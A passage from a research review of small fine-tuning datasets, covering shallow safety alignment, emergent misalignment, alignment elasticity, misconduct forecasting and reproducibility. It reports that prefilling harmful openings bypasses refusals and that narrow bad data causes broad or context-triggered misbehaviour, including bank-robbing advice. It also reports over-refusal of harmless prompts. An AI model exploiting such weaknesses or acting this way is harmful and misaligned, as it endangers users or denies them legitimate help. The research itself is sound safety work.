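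Training on safety examples also led to needless refusals. Bianchi and colleagues tried 50 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about where to "shoot a photo". The model trained on 2,000 safety examples responded to more than half of them as though they were harmful. The researchers suspect that the set had too few harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. If so, a set of the same size with more such requests might avoid the problem, but they didn't test one.

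The wording of the examples also mattered. Models that had learned to refuse harmful questions complied more often when a harmful request was phrased as an instruction. Similarly, the model with no safety training could already reject hateful claims, but did so only for some kinds of request. It usually said no when asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, but would write an argument for the same claim when asked to.

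Bianchi and colleagues tested only direct requests. They expected that expert attackers would still find ways around the refusals.

### Safety in the first few tokens

Even with far more safety training, a model's safeguards can be easy to bypass. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) studied Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta had trained on more than a million human comparisons. The model complied with none of the study's 330 harmful requests and began 96% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

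The researchers then made each of the base model's responses begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". Although the model had no safety training, the share of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. In ordinary text, people who begin by refusing seldom go on to help, so the base model had already learned how to continue a refusal.

To see how deep Meta's safety training went, the researchers took harmful responses from another model and compared the chat model's predictions with the base model's at each token. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

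$$D_k = \sum_{v} P_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})\,\log\frac{P_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{P_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

Here *x* is the request, *y*<sub>&lt;*k*</sub> is the part of the harmful response before token *k*, and *v* runs over every possible next token. The divergence is zero when the two models make the same prediction. If the base model gave two tokens 50% each and the chat model gave them 95% and 5%, the divergence would be about 0.5.

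The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that. Safety training had changed how the model began a response but had done little to change how it continued a harmful one. Changing the beginning is enough to pass an ordinary test. If a model starts a harmful response once in a thousand tries but would finish it 99% of the time, a tester would see about one harmful response in a thousand. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful response, the chat model continued harmfully 42.1% of the time, and with 40 tokens, 57.0% of the time.

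Qi and colleagues attribute the problem to the training data. People don't naturally write examples in which an assistant starts helping with a crime and then refuses. If a model always refuses immediately during RLHF, it produces no harmful openings for the reward model to penalise. Collecting more of the usual examples would therefore not teach a model to refuse once it has started to comply.

They repaired this with 256 examples, each pairing a harmful request with a harmful response and a refusal. Half the time, the model trained on the refusal alone. The other half, it saw up to 100 tokens of the harmful response and had to switch abruptly to the refusal. To keep the model useful, the researchers also mixed in ordinary requests with the chat model's own responses. The rate of harmful responses fell from 42.1% to 2.8% when the model was given the first five tokens of a harmful response,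 and from 57.0% to 4.5% when it was given 40. Its win rate on ordinary requests fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

These 256 examples corrected a weakness that remained after Meta's much larger effort. But they built on that effort, so the result doesn't show that 256 examples could make a base model safe.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) helps explain why so few examples were enough. It reports that a model's internal state signals harm more clearly as a harmful response goes on, especially at the markers that normally open the assistant's turn. The model can apparently detect harm without acting on it, so the repair may have needed only to make it act on what it already detects. Changing the preference training can also help. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total as standard DPO, and the improvement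 extended well past the opening words.

### Drifting back toward pretraining

Small amounts of fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety, sometimes even when the new data is harmless. Qi and colleagues found that this training most affects the first few tokens of a model's response, and they propose a loss that resists changes to the first five. With this loss, two chat models complied with fewer than 4% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on three ordinary tasks. They learned most of the tasks about as well as with the usual loss, though Llama 2 solved 37.4% of grade-school maths problems, compared with 41.7% under the usual loss.

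Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a more general explanation. They argue that models are elastic, meaning that a model disturbed by new training tends to return to the behaviour it learned in pretraining. Like Vergara-Browne and colleagues, they use compression as a measure: the compressed length of a dataset, divided by its original length, shows how well the model fits it. After adjusting this rate to make datasets comparable, they derive how it changes when a little new data disturbs the model. Up to a constant factor,

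$$\Delta_{\text{alignment}} \approx \frac{|D_{\text{pretraining}}|}{|D_{\text{alignment}}|}\;\Delta_{\text{pretraining}}$$

where each Δ is the loss of fit to a dataset and |*D*| is the dataset's size. The smaller dataset suffers more, much as the weaker of two linked springs stretches further. Taken literally, the formula implies that LIMA would lose its fit to the fine-tuning set nearly two million times as fast as its fit to the pretraining text.

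That reading takes the proof too literally, because the proof assumes the model learns from all its data together, with each part counting in proportion to its size. Real training happens in stages, and recent data can count for far more than its size suggests, as Baines and colleagues found in their trading world.

The experiments support a weaker version of the claim. The researchers saved copies of a model at three points during fine-tuning and trained the copies on each other's responses. In all 27 comparisons, the loss was lower when a later copy learned from an earlier one than when the earlier copy learned from the later one. But some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The training text also differed between the two cases, so the earlier copies' responses may have been easier to predict.

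They also trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe conversation or positive film reviews, then on examples of the opposite. Models given more of the safe or positive examples started the second stage with higher scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The initial fall was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. These results are evidence against the idea that more good examples will make good behaviour last. They also suggest that the extensive pretraining that makes small sets effective could make their effects easier to undo.

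The experiment doesn't prove that models were returning to their pretraining, though. The later examples taught the opposite behaviour directly, so one would expect the score to fall anyway. Ji and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't tested elasticity across all of pretraining and alignment.

### Narrow examples, broad misconduct

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning on a few thousand examples can make a model behave badly on subjects the examples don't cover. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws and did not warn the user. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment.

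Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. A GPT-4o model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct advice in the same fields did not have this effect.

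GPT-4o can't have learned about bank robbery from examples of bad car maintenance advice. Wang and colleagues think that it learned to imitate many characters in pretraining, including villains, and that training it on bad advice makes it more likely to act like a villain in general, because villains are likely to give such advice. To test this, they split the model's internal activity into separate features and found one that responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it improved the behaviour of the models trained on bad advice. Training on bad advice therefore also elicits behaviour learned in pretraining, though in this case the behaviour is unwanted.

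Reported rates of misalignment vary widely. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original study's rate was 20% on eight questions the researchers had picked afterwards as interesting, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. They fine-tuned 12 open models on flawed code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were clearly more misaligned in both of two runs, and three others were more misaligned in one run. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, stopping earlier would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the training was meant to teach.

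These two models were also the only ones with consistent misalignment among those tested above 200 billion parameters, but smaller models can become misaligned too. Flawed code seems to be a fairly weak trigger. Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier work in which Qwen3-32B showed no misalignment after training on flawed code but about 42% after bad medical advice. Tice and colleagues' much smaller models also became broadly misaligned after training on bad advice. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 27% to 35% on 168 unrelated prompts after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice. Flawed code still affects newer large models, however. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), it lowered alignment scores in all four model families tested, including Qwen3.5-397B.

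The low rates deserve some scepticism. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored the same responses with different judges and cut-offs, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but odd text, such as unpopular tastes in art and design, and 5.9% of its coherent responses counted as misaligned. A rate of a few percent could therefore reflect the judge or the strangeness of the data, but a rate near 30% is much harder to explain this way. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report that misalignment varies across questions and is partly predictable from the model's internal state before fine-tuning, so a test with only eight questions can easily miss or exaggerate it.

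### Good examples can reverse the damage, up to a point

A small set of examples can repair a misaligned model as well as damage one. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had learned from 6,000 flawed coding answers and trained it on secure ones. After 120 examples, its misalignment score was 0.1%. Training the damaged model instead on 120 good answers about health, which is unrelated to coding, brought the score down to 0.5%. The repair took a fiftieth as many examples as the damage, probably because GPT-4o, unlike a base model, had already been thoroughly trained by OpenAI as a well-behaved assistant.

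The repair may also be less complete than it appears from these scores. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on flawed code, then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The model seemed almost perfectly behaved on the usual questions. But when asked to answer as code, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, whereas the original GPT-4o never did.

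The contrast was far greater when the training set mixed good and bad examples. With 20% flawed code and 80% good conversation, the misalignment rate stayed below 0.4% on the usual questions but reached 22.3% with the code-style prompt. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

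The good examples had taught these models to behave well in most situations but had not removed the bad behaviour from the rest. So the symmetry between good and bad examples is limited, because a few bad examples do harm if they affect behaviour in even one kind of situation, while good examples have to work in all of them. A developer's real data is much like the mixed sets, because any bad examples left in it will be far outnumbered by good ones.

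### Predicting the effect from the data

One advantage of a small set is that somebody can read all of it. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested whether reading the data is enough to predict its effect on a model. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets, most of which had deliberate flaws, and tested for 16 kinds of misconduct, such as flattery and deception. The forecaster had to predict whether a given dataset would make a given model significantly worse in one of these ways, and by more than harmless fine-tuning would.

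Leading language models did poorly when asked directly to predict whether misconduct would increase. The researchers scored them by AUROC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where misconduct increased than to one where it didn't. Random guessing scores 0.5, and the models scored between 0.48 and 0.65, even though they could see 100 of the training examples. Many of the flawed examples were hard to spot because the researchers had kept only those that got past a safety monitor.

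Predicting what misconduct a dataset would cause after fine-tuning worked better when the task was split into parts. One language model searched the whole dataset and wrote a report on its flaws. Another used the report to rate how consistently the data pushed towards each kind of misconduct. These ratings also showed how broad the push was. A simple statistical model combined the measures of consistency and breadth with how often that misconduct had appeared after other fine-tuning runs and how prone the target model already was to it. This method scored 0.80 on new datasets and on models stronger than any it had learned from. In a test where half the cases were positive, it was right 69.7% of the time.

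That is useful for deciding which datasets to check more closely, but not for declaring one safe. The researchers measured misconduct with multiple-choice questions, and their forecasts were less helpful for predicting open-ended behaviour. When they used the forecasts to remove suspect examples from a real chat dataset, GPT-4.1 chose fewer misaligned answers on the multiple-choice test, but the improvement in an audit of its conversations was within the margin of error. The method has also been tried only on datasets of about a thousand examples, which should be the easiest to inspect.

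### Average conduct and the worst case

Most of these studies measure how a model behaves on average. If *h*(*x*) is the chance of a harmful response to prompt *x*, they estimate the first of these quantities, while someone worried about misuse or rare disasters needs to know the second:

$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_i) \qquad\qquad \text{worst case} = \max_{x}\, h(x)$$

The average covers *n* test prompts, and the maximum covers every prompt the model might ever receive.

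| Study | What it tested | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | Direct harmful requests | Average |
| Qi and colleagues | Direct requests, then several kinds of attack | Average, then an approach to the worst case |
| Ji and colleagues | Held-back prompts | Average |
| Wang and colleagues | 44 prompts likely to draw out misconduct | Average over difficult prompts |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | 240 neutral sentences to complete | Average |
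| Dubiński and colleagues | Ordinary prompts, then prompts resembling the bad data | Average, then known weak spots |
| *Alignment Forecasting* | 200 multiple-choice questions per kind of misconduct | Average |

A model can pass every test prompt and still produce many harmful responses in use. Llama 2 7B Chat complied with none of 330 harmful requests, but with a sample of that size, the true rate on similar requests could still be as high as 0.9%, or 9,000 harmful responses per million requests. Attackers also don't choose prompts at random, so they may succeed more often. When its response had already begun harmfully, the same model continued harmfully in more than half of cases.

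Small sets have so far done much better at improving a model's average behaviour than its worst-case behaviour. The 256 examples of Qi and colleagues are the best evidence that a few examples can improve both. They helped even against attacks that search by computer for text that defeats a model's refusals, which the training examples did not include. The success rate of these attacks fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on the 330 requests, and from 65.6% to 19.0% on another set. A better search could find more successful attacks, so these figures are only a lower limit on how badly the model can behave.

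## What other researchers can reproduce

Another team could check results like these by rerunning the fine-tuning with the same examples, base model and settings, or by trying the same examples on a different base model. Both take little compute when the curated set is small. The team could also rebuild the base model with some of the pretraining data removed or changed, to find out what the fine-tuning depended on. A small curated set doesn't make that easier, and outsiders can't do it at all if the developer keeps the pretraining data secret, as Alibaba does for the Qwen models behind LIMO and s1.

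Simple reruns can closely match the original results. *Match the Canvas, Not Just the Answer* (2026) reproduced four published results for two methods of fine-tuning LLaDA-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, using each original paper's data, number of training passes and test settings. All four scores were within 0.61 percentage points of the originals. One method scored 79.30% on grade-school maths, compared with the 79.40% its developers had reported.

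Repeating a training run exactly is harder, but may matter less if the trained model is public. In *The learner who does not learn* (2026), a study of language models as tutors, the researchers trained each version once and didn't fix the random seed, which determines the random choices made during training, so nobody can train identical models again. But they released the trained parameters, which anyone can use to reproduce every analysis in the paper.

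### An audit of LIMA

LIMA should be easy to check because its training set is under 3 megabytes. The research group GAIR hosts the set online, and GAIR's *Dataset for LIMA* gives the terms. Researchers must log in, accept the conditions and share their contact details to get the files. The licence is CC BY-NC-SA, which rules out commercial use, unless the source material requires a stricter one.

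| What a full check needs | Available? |
|---|---|
| The 1,000 training examples and 30 dialogues | Yes, after accepting the terms |
| The 300 test prompts | Yes, on the same terms |
| Step size, batch size, dropout, number of passes | Yes, in the paper |
| The 50 development prompts | Not in the dataset |
| The larger Stack Exchange sets, up to 32,000 examples | Not in the dataset |
| LIMA's trained parameters | Not offered with the dataset or in the paper's main text |
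| The rival models' answers | Not in the dataset |

Zhou and colleagues used the missing development prompts to choose the final checkpoint by hand. A second team could save every checkpoint but would have to choose one using its own prompts and judgment. If its model turned out worse, nobody could tell whether the recipe had failed or the team had picked the wrong checkpoint.

The quantity experiment is also hard to repeat. Zhou and colleagues describe their filters in enough detail for others to build similar Stack Exchange sets, but scores and answers on the site have changed since 2023. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which graded the responses, was also scheduled for retirement.

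The public test prompts have another weakness. Their writers may have shared ideas with the writers of the training prompts, and any team that reuses the test prompts keeps that overlap. A team that wanted an independent test would have to write new prompts, and then its scores wouldn't be comparable with the original ones.

The comparison with commercial rivals can't be redone unless someone kept the answers, because the old versions of GPT-4, Claude and DaVinci003 are gone. *MetaAI*, the critical LessWrong post, guessed in 2023 that running the safety prompts on the rival models would take two to five hours of work, but nobody can do that now. A few megabytes of saved answers would have let later researchers grade them for safety, check their facts, or compare them with a new model's.

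The post's author could estimate how LIMA would have done without ties only because Zhou and colleagues reported wins, ties and losses separately. The post includes the code for that estimate, so others can check it.

### The same examples on other base models

At least four groups have fine-tuned models on the LIMA set, but none of these four used the original base model, LLaMA 65B. Their experiments therefore test whether the result carries over to other models, not whether the original numbers were right.

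| Study | Base models | Compared with | Result for the LIMA set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jha et al. | MPT, 7B and 30B | Up to 59,300 instruction examples | Better with a GPT-4 judge, worse on benchmarks |
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama 2 7B and 13B, Mistral 7B | The 1,000 longest Alpaca responses | Worse on two models, but not on Llama 2 13B |
| Harada and colleagues | Ten models of about 7B to 9B | 1,000 examples each from Alpaca and UltraChat | No substantial advantage |
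| Moon and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B | The 1,000 longest Alpaca responses | Better or worse, depending on training settings |

Jha et al. came closest to repeating the original experiment, using LIMA's own 300 test prompts. GPT-4 preferred the larger MPT model trained on the LIMA set to one trained on 56,200 other examples 60.7% of the time. However, the LIMA-trained model did worse on 34 benchmarks, particularly at reading comprehension. Jha et al. then trained the same base model on a random 1,000 of the 56,200 examples. It matched the model trained on all of them on the benchmarks, but GPT-4 preferred the LIMA-trained model to it 79.5% of the time. The experiment therefore reproduced both LIMA's success with a judge and the critics' complaint that such judging misses some weaknesses. It also suggests that the kind of examples mattered more than their number on both tests.

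Results can depend heavily on the base model. Zhao and colleagues' set of long responses beat the LIMA set on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B but not on the larger Llama 2 13B. After training on the LIMA set, Llama 2 7B won less than 3% of its comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0. This doesn't contradict the original 18% against GPT-4, because the base model, comparison model and prompts were all different.

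In the largest comparison, *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025), Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues ran 1,070 fine-tunes on 12 base models and ten datasets, and mainly report results for ten of the models. When every dataset was cut to 1,000 examples, training on LIMA's data gave no substantial gain over training on Alpaca's or UltraChat's. They also trained three of the models on 20,000 examples and found no consistent advantage over 1,000. These results support LIMA's claim that a small dataset is enough, but not its claim that careful curation is the reason.

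The researchers may have accidentally put the LIMA set at a disadvantage. They list it as having 1,330 examples, which is exactly the total of the 1,030 training items and 300 test items that GAIR released. The test items are prompts without answers, so if the researchers drew their 1,000 examples at random from the whole list, nearly a quarter had no response to imitate. They don't say whether they left out the test items, but a published list of the examples they used would show this.

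Harada and colleagues also found that a dataset's effects varied more between models than the relationships between tests did. Two datasets could complement each other on one base model and conflict on another. Djuhera and colleagues' results also depended on the model. They measured the Tülu 3 mix's four-point lead over SmolTalk on HumanEval's short programs using Llama 3.1 8B. When they repeated the comparison on SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters, the model was too weak at programming to reveal any difference, solving three of the 164 problems with either dataset.

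### Settings that change the winner

Two teams using the same base model and examples can reach opposite conclusions if their training settings differ. Moon, Seo and Lim (2025), in *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the LIMA set and on Zhao and colleagues' long-response set. They tried two values each for the learning rate, its schedule, the batch size and the number of epochs, 16 combinations in all. When GPT-4o compared the two models on three sets of prompts, it preferred the long-response model under some combinations and the LIMA model under others.

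The settings sometimes mattered more than one would expect any difference in data to matter. In one comparison, two models trained on the same LIMA set, but one beat the other on 146 of 180 prompts and lost on 27. Some of this gap may be luck, because Moon and colleagues appear to have trained only once per combination.

They also collected the settings that earlier studies had used to train Llama 2 7B on 1,000 general examples. Most studies made three passes through the data, while Zhou and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues made up to 15. Batch sizes ranged from 8 to 128. Over three passes, a batch size of 128 gives only about 24 parameter updates, compared with 375 for a batch size of 8. Moon and colleagues got their best results with 15 passes, so some published scores for small sets probably come from models that had barely been trained.

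This problem affects any comparison of dataset sizes. If two models each train for three passes over their data, the one with 100,000 examples gets a hundred times as many updates as the one with 1,000. If both get the same number of updates, the model with the smaller set may repeat its examples until it overfits. Moon and colleagues recommend searching for good settings for each dataset and reporting the best result, which is fairer than using one arbitrary setting for both. They say the long responses are arguably better than LIMA's by that standard, as Zhao and colleagues originally found.

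Harada and colleagues first tried 96 combinations of settings on each of six datasets. But they ran this search only on Llama 3 8B and used the resulting settings for the other models too, though those settings may not have suited all of them.

### What it costs to check

A common rule of thumb estimates the computation needed for training as

$$\text{operations} \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens the model trains on, counting repeats. LIMA's set has about 750,000 tokens, so 15 passes come to 11.25 million. For a 65-billion-parameter model, that is about 4.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations.

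In their experiments on alignment documents, Tice and colleagues put 550 billion tokens through a 6.9-billion-parameter model in each pretraining run. A run took about 20,000 hours of computing on H100s, the Nvidia chips widely used for training. By the formula, that is 1.1 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per H100 hour. At that speed, LIMA's fine-tuning would take about four H100 hours. Each pretraining run cost $35,000, or about $1.75 per H100 hour, so LIMA's fine-tuning would cost about $7.

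| Training job | H100 hours | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| LIMA's set, 15 passes, 6.9B model | 0.4 | Estimate |
| LIMA's set, 15 passes, 65B model | 4 | Estimate |
| Midtraining a 7B model on 10 billion tokens | 370 | Estimate |
| Pretraining a 6.9B model, Tice and colleagues | 20,000 | Reported |
| Pretraining LLaMA 65B | 480,000 | Estimate |

The estimates exclude the time spent loading the model and saving checkpoints, which could easily double the figure for a job this short. A team would also need at least thirteen 80-gigabyte H100s at once to train a 65-billion-parameter model, because the usual training method takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or just over a terabyte in total. Smaller models are much easier to train. Harada and colleagues report that a 1,000-example run took 30 minutes on average.

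At these prices, cost is not a good reason to train only once. Trying all 16 of Moon and colleagues' combinations on a 65-billion-parameter model, with three random seeds each, would take less than 200 H100 hours, or 1% of one of Tice and colleagues' runs. Jha et al. wrote in 2023 that they hadn't repeated their fine-tunes because of the computing required. That was more reasonable then, but without repeats they couldn't measure how much their results varied.

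The cost of human judgement is harder to reduce. LIMA's comparison with five other models took at least 1,500 judgements from crowd workers, and its authors wrote 200 of the training answers. When the fine-tuning itself costs only a few dollars, most of the budget goes to the examples and the evaluation.

Pretraining experiments have the opposite problem, since few outside groups can use 20,000 H100 hours to check a result. Tice and colleagues partly make up for this by releasing their models, data and evaluations. Other researchers could run the comparison that the study lacks by fine-tuning its baseline model on a thousand good answers to dilemmas about deception and power. If the answers were about as long as LIMA's, training would take about 0.4 H100 hours in total, split between at least two chips because the usual training method needs more memory than one has. But they couldn't tell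 from the release whether a second pretraining run would give the same result. The paper's error bars show how scores vary across eight ways of presenting the questions, not across training runs.

### How much scores change by chance

Part of the variation comes from sampling. A model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so it can solve a problem on one try and fail on the next. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) measured this on AIME 2024, the 30-problem competition test that LIMO and s1 relied on. The researchers had one trained model answer every problem eight times and repeated the whole test 16 times. The average score was 27.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points.

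That figure is based on eight answers per problem. Averaging *m* independent answers divides this kind of noise by √*m*, so the standard deviation would be about 5.7 points with one answer per problem and should be about 1 point with 32. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) found standard deviations close to this 32-answer estimate, from 0.7 to 1.2 points, for three other models on the same test.

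The share of problems solved at least once in eight tries was noisier, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points. Researchers use this kind of score to decide whether a base model already had an ability before fine-tuning, so they need many more than eight tries.

Even with extra answers, 30 questions are a tiny sample of competition maths. If a model gets half of them right, the standard error from the choice of questions can be as high as 9 points. *CircuitLens* (2026), a study of how to choose problems for reinforcement learning, leaves tests with 30 and 40 problems out of its main analysis for this reason. It makes an exception when it reports that LIMR, an earlier method for choosing a small set of problems, trailed random choice by 1.6 points on AIME 2024 over three seeds. A gap that small on 30 problems is weak evidence against LIMR.

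Training can add more noise than the test does. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the researchers changed only the random seed, which set the order of the examples and the starting values of the added parameters. Their test had 1,000 questions and a sampling error of ±3.4 points, and scores varied between training runs by roughly twice that. They concluded that they had been reporting differences too small for their test to measure. But in the *Consensus* study, three training runs of its own method varied by only 0.3 points, so no standard allowance for noise will work and each team has to measure its own.

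Hochlehnert and colleagues reported in 2025 that many published gains in reasoning shrank when they retested the models under standard conditions. LIMO's gain on AIME 2024 is about twelve problems, far too many to put down to chance, so it shows that 817 examples can help a great deal. The claim that they work better than a much larger set is more vulnerable, because it rests on a lead of only two problems over the same model trained on 114,000 examples.

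Changing the judge also adds variation. The four studies that reused LIMA's data used GPT-4, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o as judges, so their win rates can't be compared directly. Jha et al. used a date-stamped version of GPT-4 and still warned that hosted models change over time. Even a fixed version is available only as long as the company offers it. A team that uses an open-weight judge can keep a copy and get the same verdicts years later. The judge may still be biased toward style over substance, but other researchers can measure that bias. Djuhera and colleagues used an open-weight Llama model to label their data and published the labelled sets.

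### What fully open models add

With a fully open model, a researcher can test explanations of where an ability came from. The simplest step is to search the training data for the test questions, which nobody outside Alibaba can do for Qwen. The next step is to compare saved copies of the model from different stages of training, as *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* did with Olmo 3 and Hugging Face's SmolLM3.

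Researchers can also change the data and train again. The experiment that replaced "okay" with "chicken" in Olmo 3's midtraining data was possible only because the Allen Institute had published that data and a checkpoint from before midtraining. By the rule of thumb above, retraining a 7-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens takes about 370 H100 hours. Rebuilding the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from the beginning would take nearly a million GPU-hours by the developers' timings, so the intermediate checkpoints are more useful to most groups than the right to repeat the whole process.

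Developers who publish their data don't always explain how they chose it. Djuhera and colleagues point out that even the most transparent projects often omit the experiments that determined how much of each source went into the final mix. Without those experiments, an outsider who trains on the same million examples can't tell whether the developers first tried a hundred thousand and found them just as good.

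Other models also wrote much of the open instruction data. The Tülu 3 team used GPT-4o to write prompts where existing collections had gaps, and the SmolTalk team used Qwen2.5-72B for several parts of its set. Tice and colleagues used six models to write synthetic documents, two of them commercial (GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite), and another commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, to write the test questions. Anyone can read this text and train on it, but people outside the companies can't find out what data the models that wrote it were trained on. A "fully open" assistant trained on such text therefore still depends on closed models.

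Claims about the amount of data are especially hard to check when the model that generated the examples is no longer available. To test whether 1,000 examples are enough, a researcher has to compare them with sets of 10,000 and 100,000 of the same kind and quality. If the first thousand came from a commercial model that the company has since retired, nobody can generate more with it. A different model would have a different style and make different mistakes, so any change in the score could come from either the number of examples or the change of model. An open-weight model such as Qwen2.5-72B avoids this problem because anyone can keep running it, even though its own training data is secret.

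Curated sets can also change after publication. Ye and colleagues released LIMO's parameters as well as its data, a fuller release than LIMA's. In July 2025 they released a second version of the dataset, model and paper. The project's main links now lead to that version, so researchers who follow them to check the 817-example result will not be testing the original dataset and model.

### What a paper should publish

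For a claim that a small set works as well as a large one, other researchers need at least the following:

- The exact examples in both sets, with a version number, and the larger pool if the small set came from one. If a model wrote them, the prompts and the model's exact version are needed as well.
- The exact base model, with whatever its developer has disclosed about instruction data and worked solutions in its training. Results on a second base model from another developer would show whether the claim is about the data or about one model.
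- All training settings, how the researchers searched for them for each set, and the rule for choosing a checkpoint, including any prompts they used to choose.
- At least three training runs for each set, with every score, so that readers can compare the gap between the sets with the gap between identical runs.
- The trained parameters of both models. These let others run new tests without retraining anything.
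- Every test prompt, every answer from every model, including commercial rivals, and every individual verdict. At least one test should have answers that a program can check, and if a model acts as judge, others should be able to download it.

Training a 6.9-billion-parameter model separately on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples of LIMA's average length, with 15 passes over the data and three seeds for each size, would take about 140 H100 hours, or around $240 at Tice and colleagues' price. The larger expense is getting 100,000 examples as good as the first thousand. Without them, the experiment can't separate the effect of quantity from that of quality.
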